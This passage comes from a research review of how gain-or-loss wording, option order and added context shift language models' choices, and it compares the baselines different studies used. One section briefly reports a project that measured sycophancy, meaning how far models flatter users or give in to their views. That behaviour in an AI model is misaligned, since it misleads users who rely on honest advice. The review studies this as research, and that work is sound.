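Most of the changes also went in the same direction. From the gain version to the loss version, 1,301 answers changed from "uncertain" to "no" and another 681 changed from "yes" to "uncertain", which together make up 92 per cent of all the changes. Loss wording therefore made the advice more cautious, and the models also rated the proposed actions as riskier. Loss wording has the opposite effect on people in the disease problem, but these prompts describe a single attribute, the chance of success, and the evidence that listeners draw inferences is strongest for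 single-attribute framing.

The baseline comes from the three-model follow-up, which used conversational rewrites of 32 scenarios. Repeated runs of the same version disagreed in 7.1 per cent of comparisons, while gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3 per cent.

Repeating a prompt is a weaker baseline than changing its format because every token stays the same. At temperature 0, which this study used, repeated runs differ by little more than rounding error, so even changing a bracket could have a larger effect. The direction of the changes is better evidence of a framing effect, since we wouldn't expect an edit that adds no information to make advice more cautious nine times out of ten.

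The researchers already have the data for a stronger baseline, because the models saw the same scenarios with the same frame in both the original template and the conversational rewrite. Counting how often the recommendation changed between the two versions would show the effect of rewording without a change of frame.

The study also tested a remedy that put the probabilities in one standard form, so that both versions stated a 60 per cent chance of a positive outcome and a 40 per cent chance of no positive outcome. Disagreement between the gain and loss versions fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, about the same as for repeated runs. This was almost guaranteed, because the two versions had become the same prompt. The technique is useful for developers, but its success gives no evidence about why the original wordings had different effects.

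### Adding neutral text

*Robust Is Salient* (Huynh, 2026) shows how inadequate a repetition baseline can be. Seven small open models played a game in which they knew a secret pair of objects and chose one description from a short menu to help another person identify the pair. Two framings added three sentences about an opponent who also knew the pair and wanted the other person to get it wrong. The second framing explained how the opponent would argue. As a baseline, Huynh used a sentence in the same place with no mention of an opponent.

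The models' choices were deterministic, so repeating a prompt changed nothing. The neutral sentence changed 14 to 37 per cent of choices, depending on the model. If repetition had been the baseline, all of these changes would have looked like a response to content.

The two framings changed between 16 and 47 per cent of choices. They changed clearly more choices than the neutral sentence in only 3 of the 14 combinations of model and framing, by 11 to 16 percentage points. Huynh could not tell the two effects apart in the other 11, but they may still have differed, because with 108 items the test could not detect differences below about 15 points. Counting the unclear differences too, the framings changed more choices than the neutral sentence in 11 of the 14 combinations, and the average difference across all 14 was about 5 points. Some of that could come from length, since the framings had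 three sentences and the neutral baseline had one.

Huynh also could not tell whether the models had understood the framing, because on all 108 items the description that best withstands the opponent's arguments is also the one that best fits the pair. A model that anticipated the opponent would make the same choice as one that picked the most obvious description. In any case, the opponent is a new fact about the game, so a good player should sometimes change its answer, and this is not a framing effect in the strict sense.

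*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used whole passages as its neutral text. The study gave five open models 15 fictional choices about housing, energy and working arrangements, such as whether someone should buy a home or keep renting. Before each question, the models read either a real Reddit post that favored one option or a neutral post. For the question about buying a home, the neutral post explained the difference between an apartment and a condominium.

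The opinions about housing and energy moved the models 13 to 32 points towards the favored option, compared with neutral posts on the same topic. Opinions about remote and office work moved them by 12 and 16 points, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The effect of these opinions was harder to measure partly because the neutral posts about work also seemed to shift preferences. They raised support for remote work by about 8 points compared with no post, although that estimate was also uncertain.

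This is a better test of direction than Huynh's, because opposite opinions should push a model in opposite directions, and they did. But an opinion post contains someone's reasons, so it adds information rather than just describing the same facts differently.

### Paraphrasing the same decision

*Framing Matters* introduces FRAGILE, a benchmark of about 24,000 decisions between two options, including moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between people's roles. A paraphrase baseline suits FRAGILE well because the benchmark's framings also reword existing text.

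One kind of framing retells the scenario to emphasize a particular value. "A post with harmful ideology" might become "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". A second kind describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as long-term. A third makes one option more vivid. For the baseline, the researchers made paraphrases by translating the text into another language and back.

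These are the average flip rates after framing and after paraphrasing:

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% against 18.0% | 36.3% against 21.4% | 47.2% against 21.5% |
| Time horizon | 30.2% against 23.3% | 23.0% against 15.9% | 37.9% against 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% against 18.5% | 8.6% against 11.3% | 14.0% against 14.0% |

Value-laden narration flipped roughly twice as many answers as paraphrasing did. Near-ties cannot explain all of this increase, because flips with a large shift in probability were also about twice as common as after paraphrasing (35 against 17 per cent for Mistral, and 36 against 18 per cent for Qwen). Vividness flipped no more answers than paraphrasing did, so without the baseline, a flip rate of up to 17 per cent could easily have been mistaken for a framing effect.

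The result for time horizon depends heavily on medical triage, where framing flipped 79 per cent of Llama's decisions and paraphrasing flipped 42 per cent. For Mistral, the figures were 56 and 12.5 per cent. In the other three domains, neither model's flip rate after framing exceeded its paraphrasing baseline by more than 5 points, and on moral dilemmas both models flipped less often after framing than after paraphrasing. In triage, calling one option's consequences immediate and the other's distant may simply give the model medical information about which case is more urgent.

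Some of the framings also changed the facts. In one of the paper's examples of value-laden narration, the original scenario describes a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization", but the new version calls it "certain and absolute". An example of time framing changes the community's "immediate needs" to its "enduring needs". The language model that checked the benchmark's quality gave both examples the highest score. On average, it gave the value-laden versions 4.4 out of 5 for keeping the facts, where 4 allows a change to one minor detail. Some flips may therefore have been sensible responses to a different situation.

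The researchers also recorded which option the model chose at first, then wrote framings to favor the other one. The paraphrases favored neither option. This makes the comparison unfair, because a user's wording will sometimes support what the model would have chosen anyway. If framings against the first choice flip 40 per cent of answers and framings in its favor flip 10 to 20 per cent, an even mixture would flip 25 to 30 per cent, much closer to the paraphrase rate of about 20 per cent.

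Using only framings that favor the option the model did not choose at baseline also makes the direction of the flips uninformative, because with two options, any flip must go to the favored one. A fairer design would use framings that favor each option equally often and count how many answers match the favored option.

Like other paraphrases, these may carry hints of their own, which would make the baseline too high. But translating a text into another language and back probably changes fewer words than retelling it from a new angle, which would make the baseline too low.

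### Crossing framing with order

Another approach varies framing and order in the same experiment, using every combination of the two. Fitch (2026) did this in *Words Speak Louder Than Order* with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. Each prompt contained an older official guideline and a recent team update that recommended different things, such as the project-management methods Agile and Waterfall. Fitch swapped the order of the documents, their recommendations, or both, and measured the log odds that the model would choose Waterfall in each case.

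Suppose that the model leans towards the word "Waterfall" by 0.5, towards the newer document by 1, and towards whichever document comes first by 0.25. The four versions then give:

| | First document | Second document | Log odds of Waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | Older: Agile | Newer: Waterfall | 0.5 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.25 |
| $e_2$ | Newer: Waterfall | Older: Agile | 0.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.75 |
| $e_3$ | Older: Waterfall | Newer: Agile | 0.5 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.25 |
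| $e_4$ | Newer: Agile | Older: Waterfall | 0.5 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.75 |

Two sums recover the effects of source and position, and the preference for the word cancels out:

$$\text{source} = \frac{e_1+e_2-e_3-e_4}{4} = 1 \qquad \text{position} = \frac{e_1-e_2-e_3+e_4}{4} = -0.25$$

In the real experiment, the source effect was 1.05 and the position effect was −0.27, so the source effect was about four times as large. The negative sign means that the model favors the first document. Moving a word from the older document to the newer one multiplied its odds by about 8, while moving it from second place to first multiplied them by 1.7. When Fitch compared the sizes of the two effects for each pair of words, the source effect was larger by 0.77 on average.

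The ratio of four to one comes from a single template. In a similar template that repeated the word "is" before each recommendation, the ratio was about 2.5 to one. Across all ten templates, the position effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, and a source effect of 1.05 would be only slightly larger than the largest of these. A baseline from one template can therefore be several times too high or too low for another.

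The study covers one model and 13 pairs of words. Its source labels give the model real information, because a recent update is a good reason to prefer one recommendation to another. The result is reassuring about how the model weighs evidence against position, but it doesn't show what happens when two descriptions give the same facts.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) come closer to a classic framing test in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* They studied Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, in the original version of this standard problem and in an adapted one. They worded each version in terms of gains and in terms of losses, presented the options in both orders, and ran each combination 250 times.

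Jev chose the certain option in all but 15 of 2,000 responses. All 15 came from the original version with loss wording and the gamble listed first. In the original version, loss wording raised the share of gambles by an average of 3 percentage points, and so did listing the gamble first. Jev's choices were no more sensitive to the framing than to the order.

The probabilities moved much more. In the original version, loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by 34 points, averaged over both orders. In the adapted version, it lowered that probability by 11 points. Within each version, the effect had the same direction in both orders, so a preference for one position cannot explain it. But the reversal between two versions of the same problem is hard to reconcile with any account in which loss wording has a consistent meaning, whether as a clue to what the user wants or as a learned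 association with gambling. Jev may have learned the famous result from its training data and reproduced it only for the familiar text. Each scenario was run hundreds of times, so the figures are precise, but two scenarios are too few to show how common the pattern is.

Order mattered more in another of the study's tasks, where Jev chose between eliminating one risk and achieving a larger reduction in total harm. Reversing the options lowered the share of responses favoring the larger reduction from 99.6 to 65.6 per cent. Option order can have a far larger effect on Jev's choices than gain or loss wording had in the framing task.

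Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu varied format as well as order in a separate experiment with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7. The models made 24 everyday choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action, such as whether to try a new folding method on ten sets of greeting cards before using it on all eighty. Before choosing, they read an account of failures or successes in another setting. Each question appeared in six formats and two answer orders.

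With no account of failure or success in the prompt, the models chose the less cautious action 43 per cent of the time. On average, accounts of failure lowered this by 25 percentage points and accounts of success raised it by 25. Because the baseline prompt had no added passage, the comparison can't rule out an effect of length. But length alone could not explain why the two kinds of account moved choices in opposite directions, and the average pattern held in all six formats.

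The direction of the effect was less reliable for individual models. When the same passages appeared in a software tool's output instead of the user's message, accounts of failure made Mistral Small 3.2 less cautious. This reversal may mean little, because the model's original effect was a reduction of only 5 points and was not clearly different from zero. The effect kept the same direction in the other four models in that comparison.

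### Size and direction compared

The table sets out the excess over each baseline, in percentage points unless stated otherwise:

| Study | Framing | Baseline | Excess | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* | Gain or loss | Repeated runs | 27 | Loss wording made advice more cautious |
| Huynh | Warning about an opponent | Neutral sentence | About 5 on average, clear in 3 of 14 cases | Impossible to tell |
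| Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu | Opinion posts | Neutral posts on the same topic | 12 to 32 | Towards the opinion, but uncertain for work |
| *Framing Matters* | Values | Paraphrase | 21 | Fixed by the design |
| *Framing Matters* | Time horizon | Paraphrase | 9 | Fixed by the design |
| *Framing Matters* | Vividness | Paraphrase | 0 | Fixed by the design |
| Fitch | Newer or older source | Order of documents | 0.77 in log odds | Towards the newer source |
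| Imperatrice and colleagues | Gain or loss | Order of options | None in choices | Reversed between two versions |

The figures for *Framing Matters* are averages over six models. No row combines a change in description alone with a strong baseline and a free choice of direction. The gain-loss advice study has the best framing manipulation and clear evidence of direction, but the weakest baseline. The opinion posts have a strong baseline and a clear direction in two of three topics, but they add new content. Together, these two make it likely that some effects of context and wording are systematic. Value-laden narration supports the same conclusion less firmly, because the facts were altered and the framings were aimed in a particular direction. Vividness, Jev's choices and most of Huynh's comparisons give little evidence of anything more than ordinary sensitivity to the prompt.

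### Effects that remain when the user's wishes are clear

None of these studies measured a model's inferences about what the user wanted, so none isolates the effect of those inferences. Two included conditions that should have weakened such inferences.

In the gain-loss advice study, one prompt instructed the models to base their recommendation on the probabilities and not on whether the wording was positive or negative. This gave any model that had treated "will not" as a hint about the user's wishes an explicit reason to ignore it. Disagreement between the gain and loss versions fell from 34 to 23 per cent, still well above the 7 per cent for repeated runs, and the difference in rated risk fell by more than half. The instruction therefore removed some of the effect, as expected if the models were inferring the user's wishes from the wording, but much of it remained.

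The part that disappeared may not have been an inference either, because a model can follow an instruction to correct a known bias without inferring anything about the user. Instructions can also cause changes of their own. In *Framing Matters*, the overall flip rate of the three models rose from 22–32 per cent to 51–53 per cent when they were told to evaluate the options objectively, which is about the rate that tossing a coin for each answer would produce.

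Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu left less to infer by stating exactly what mattered to the user. They asked five open models to choose, from two products, the cheapest that met a list of requirements, such as at least 65 watts of power for a charger. Only one product was correct. Before choosing, the models read reviews about irrelevant qualities such as packaging and the tone of customer service.

Favorable reviews of the wrong product raised its probability of being chosen by 19 points, and unfavorable ones raised it by 17. This is hard to explain as a guess about what the user wanted, because the user had already said, and criticism should not make a product more attractive. Mentioning the product at all seems to have made the models more likely to choose it. The reviews added text, and this experiment had no neutral passage for comparison, so the result doesn't rule out inference in the gain-loss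 study. But it shows that an effect can be large and consistently favor one option even when the user has no unstated wish for the model to infer.

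## Whether order and framing effects disappear together

If framing effects come from the same instability as order effects, both should shrink as models improve. If framing effects instead come from the model inferring what the user wants, order effects should still shrink, but framing effects should persist, or even grow, wherever the wording is evidence of that.

Extended reasoning seems to reduce position effects in most of the models tested, while *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* found that gain or loss wording still changes the advice recent models give. This looks like the pattern the intent explanation predicts, but the results come from different models doing different tasks. A proper test has to measure both effects in the same models.

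### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, did this with 20 models, six of which were intermediate training versions of others, and 360 people in the United States. Everyone chose between the same three pairs of gambles:

| First option | Second option | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
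| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

In the loss version, the word "Lose" came before each amount. Every pair appeared in both orders, and the models answered each question ten times.

Let $p(x)$ be the share of replies that choose a particular gamble in situation $x$. Order consistency is 1 minus the average change in that share when the options swap places:

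$$C_{\text{order}} = 1 - \text{average}\,\big|p(\text{listed first}) - p(\text{listed second})\big|$$

A model that takes a gamble 90 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second would score 0.5. Frame consistency compares the gain and loss versions:

$$C_{\text{frame}} = 1 - \text{average}\,\big|p(\text{gain}) - (1 - p(\text{loss}))\big|$$

Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored high on both measures, while conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored much lower. People were closer to the reasoning models. The reasoning models' choices also had correlations of 0.86 or more with those of a hypothetical agent that always takes the higher average payoff, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models.

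The open models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each come in a conversational version and a version trained for reasoning. In every pair, the reasoning version behaved like the other reasoning models. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference. But Olmo's developers built its conversational version from an early version of the reasoning model, so some reasoning training is not enough by itself. The difference may depend on whether the model works through the problem before it answers.

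### Problems with the frame score

Taken at face value, these results favor the instability explanation, since the two effects disappear together. But losing $3,500 is a different outcome from gaining $3,500, whereas 200 survivors and 400 deaths out of 600 are the same outcome. A sensible chooser should reverse its choice when gains become losses, and the formula for frame consistency rewards exactly that. These are the scores that different choosers would get on the second pair:

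| Chooser | Takes the gamble for gains | Takes the gamble for losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better average | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Cautious with gains, bold with losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always picks the first option, here the gamble | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The second chooser shows the pattern that psychologists usually associate with framing, but gets a perfect score. A model that overlooked the word "Lose" and answered both versions the same way would score 0, so a low score can mean that a model responds too little to the frame.

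The last row is the most relevant to whether the effects disappear together. A model that always picks the first option gets 0 for order consistency. It also gets 0 for frame consistency if the researchers score each order separately, as their formula implies. A strong order effect can therefore produce a low frame score by itself, and removing that effect would raise both scores.

The human scores are also hard to interpret because Ge and colleagues pooled everyone's choices. A group that split evenly on every question would look perfectly consistent even if each member had changed their mind.

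### When arithmetic settles the choice

The gambles also have a best answer for anyone who wants the highest average payoff. A reasoning model may ignore the frame because it calculates that answer, but it might still respond to wording when it has to infer part of what a user is asking for.

Ge and colleagues' other results fit this. When they replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the averages became harder to calculate, and most of the open reasoning models' choices shifted well away from the option with the higher average payoff. The choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed much less.

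Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave five models options with equal average payoffs, so calculating the averages could not identify a best choice. The models could choose a certain outcome, a moderate risk or a high risk in stories about business, sport and military crises. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 worked out the averages in about 85 per cent of its military decisions, but still took significantly more risk under loss wording in two of the four military stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much the same with its thinking mode on or off. In the sports story, loss wording raised its risk score (on a scale of 0 to 2) by 1.68 with thinking and 1.80 without.

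These stories changed the situation as well as its description. With two minutes left, the team was tied in the gain version but 15 points behind in the loss version, and being that far behind gives a coach good reason to gamble. Payne then removed the stories and posed the choice in mathematical symbols. Under either frame, both o3 and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, said the options were equally good in at least 96 per cent of replies. So a model can show no framing effect even without extended reasoning if the question is plainly a calculation.

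*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) comes closer to testing reasoning directly. The study gave seven models 30 management decisions covering six biases and switched reasoning on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, leaving the models otherwise unchanged. Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Changing the frame moved answers by about a third of the response scale on average, in the opposite direction from the usual human effect, and more reasoning did not reliably shrink that shift.

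GPT-5.1 was one of the stable models in the gambling study, so its stability there may not carry over to questions of judgement. But only five of Kraishan's 30 decisions tested framing. Kraishan also did not vary the order of the options, so the persistent framing effect can't be compared with order effects in the same task.

### Large framing gaps in models that answer directly

Models that answer without extended reasoning can show very large framing effects. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this in November 2026 with four problems modelled on the disease problem. The problems concerned an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and each had a gain wording and a loss wording. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven information cards, with a limit of two, three or four. The cards covered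 topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the certain option under gain wording than under loss wording:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
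| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The sharp fall after the first column is difficult to interpret. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they could have pushed models towards the certain option without making them less sensitive to wording. The cards also described outcomes as both saved and lost, which exposed the models to some of the other frame. The prompt changed too. Models with no cards answered at once, while the others first had to name the cards they wanted.

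When the number of cards rose from two to four and the prompt stayed the same, the gap shrank in four models but grew in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, so more information does not reliably weaken the effect.

Both explanations are consistent with a smaller gap. A model that infers intent relies less on hints from the wording when it has more facts, and a model with no settled answer has fewer near-ties when those facts favor one side. The increase in GPT-4o-mini's gap fits neither explanation well.

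Paraphrases that kept the frame the same changed the no-card gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, so the exact size of a gap is not very informative. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, the problem most like the textbook example. The prompts also told the models they were participants in a decision-making study. This may have encouraged them to produce the textbook result, since naming the experiment had a large effect on gpt-oss-120B in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*.

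In a study of 198 students, those who opened no more than one card chose the certain option 19 percentage points more often in the gain problems than in the loss problems. When students opened more cards, there was no clear difference. But the students decided how many cards to open and always saw the two gain problems first, so this comparison cannot show whether information reduces framing effects in people.

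Chandramouli and Gernand randomized the position of the certain option and published the models' replies. If the published files record that position, anyone could calculate the order effect for the same six models and see whether it shrinks along with the framing gap.

### General capability and hypothetical questions

Researchers can also test whether the effect of wording weakens as general capability increases. In a small 2026 project, researchers reworded requests for 14 models in 26 ways and scored how sycophantic the replies were, meaning how far they flattered the user or gave in to the user's views. Presenting a request as hypothetical raised the scores, but by less in more capable models.

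This is weak evidence of a trend. The sycophancy test used only three original requests, with four replies to each reworded version, and a few weak Llama models accounted for much of the relationship. The researchers also picked this result from many combinations of test and rewording, most of which showed no clear pattern. Calling a situation hypothetical also indicates that it may not be real, so some change in the model's reply could be appropriate.

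### Reasoning can change what a model infers from words

Reasoning might reduce framing effects by stopping a model from drawing an inference from the framing, so even a clear drop would not show that the effects had come from instability.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found this with the words "some" and "or". Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". The researchers asked each model what the speaker believed, varying only how much the model reasoned. With full reasoning, 30 of 40 open models became less likely to draw such inferences from "some", "or" or both, and so did GPT-5. Qwen3-8B drew the inference from "some" 28 percentage points less often. DeepSeek-V4 became more likely to draw such inferences.

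Models often got better at inferences that depended on context. Qwen3-8B became 17.5 points better at interpreting indirect answers to questions. *BrainBench* (2026) also found that extended thinking helped Claude Opus 4.6 most on questions about social and implied intent, where accuracy rose by 33 points, compared with 3 points overall.

A framing effect could depend on either kind of inference. Inferring a user's worry from a whole message resembles understanding an indirect answer, while inferring something from the user's choice of "saved" instead of "die" resembles the inference from "some". Reasoning could strengthen the first kind of inference and weaken the second.

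The numbers in the disease problem add a complication. Payne cites the psychologist David Mandel, who found that the framing effect in people largely disappears once researchers account for how participants read the quantities. Someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, has been told about two different programmes. Kou and colleagues did not test numbers, but if reasoning changes how a model reads them, it could change the framing effect without affecting the model's stability or its view of the user.

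The amount of reasoning matters too. Qwen3-8B drew the inference from "some" 37 points more often when it was stopped after 128 tokens of reasoning than when it did no reasoning. The rate fell below the no-reasoning level only when the limit was above 512 tokens. An experiment that compared no reasoning with a single fixed amount could therefore find either an increase or a decrease, depending on the amount chosen.

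### The missing experiment

A direct test would use models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Each model would receive the same scenarios in gain and loss wording, with two kinds of separator and both orders of the options, for a total of eight prompts per scenario. Testing every combination would let researchers calculate the effects of frame, separator and order separately, as Fitch did for source and position.

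The scenarios should be of three types. In the first, the user states a goal and arithmetic determines the answer. For example, the user asks for the programme with the most survivors on average, and one programme is clearly better. In the second, the user states a goal that needs no arithmetic, such as ruling out any chance that everyone dies. In the third, the user asks for advice without revealing any attitude to risk, so this is the only type where the model could learn much more from the wording about what the user wants.

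The explanations predict different results when reasoning is switched on:

| Source of the framing effect | Order and separator effects | Framing effect, goal stated | Framing effect, goal left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same instability as order effects | Shrink | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Inference about the user | Shrink | Small throughout, or shrinks | Persists or grows |
| A fixed association between loss words and certain answers | Shrink | Persists | Persists |

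If the framing effect vanished in the first type of scenario but survived in the other two, the stability of reasoning models in the gambling study would probably be due to arithmetic. If it survived only when the goal was open, that would strongly support the intent explanation.

The same models should also answer questions that test whether they take "some" to imply "not all" and "or" to imply "not both". If reasoning reduced both these inferences and the framing effect, the framing effect could have shrunk because of a change in how the model interprets words, so the reduction would not count as evidence for instability.

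Researchers should run each prompt repeatedly and record how much reasoning the model actually does. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens for GPT-5.1, but the model used about 117 tokens on average at each limit.

The number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs. If the framing effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average has a standard error of about 11 points over five scenarios and 2.5 points over 100. With 100 scenarios, three levels of reasoning and 20 runs of each prompt, each model would give 48,000 replies.

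The scenarios should also leave room for answers to change in both directions. With cards available, the six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study chose the certain option at least 96 per cent of the time under gain wording. At that level, even a substantial shift in a model's underlying preference would hardly change its answers.
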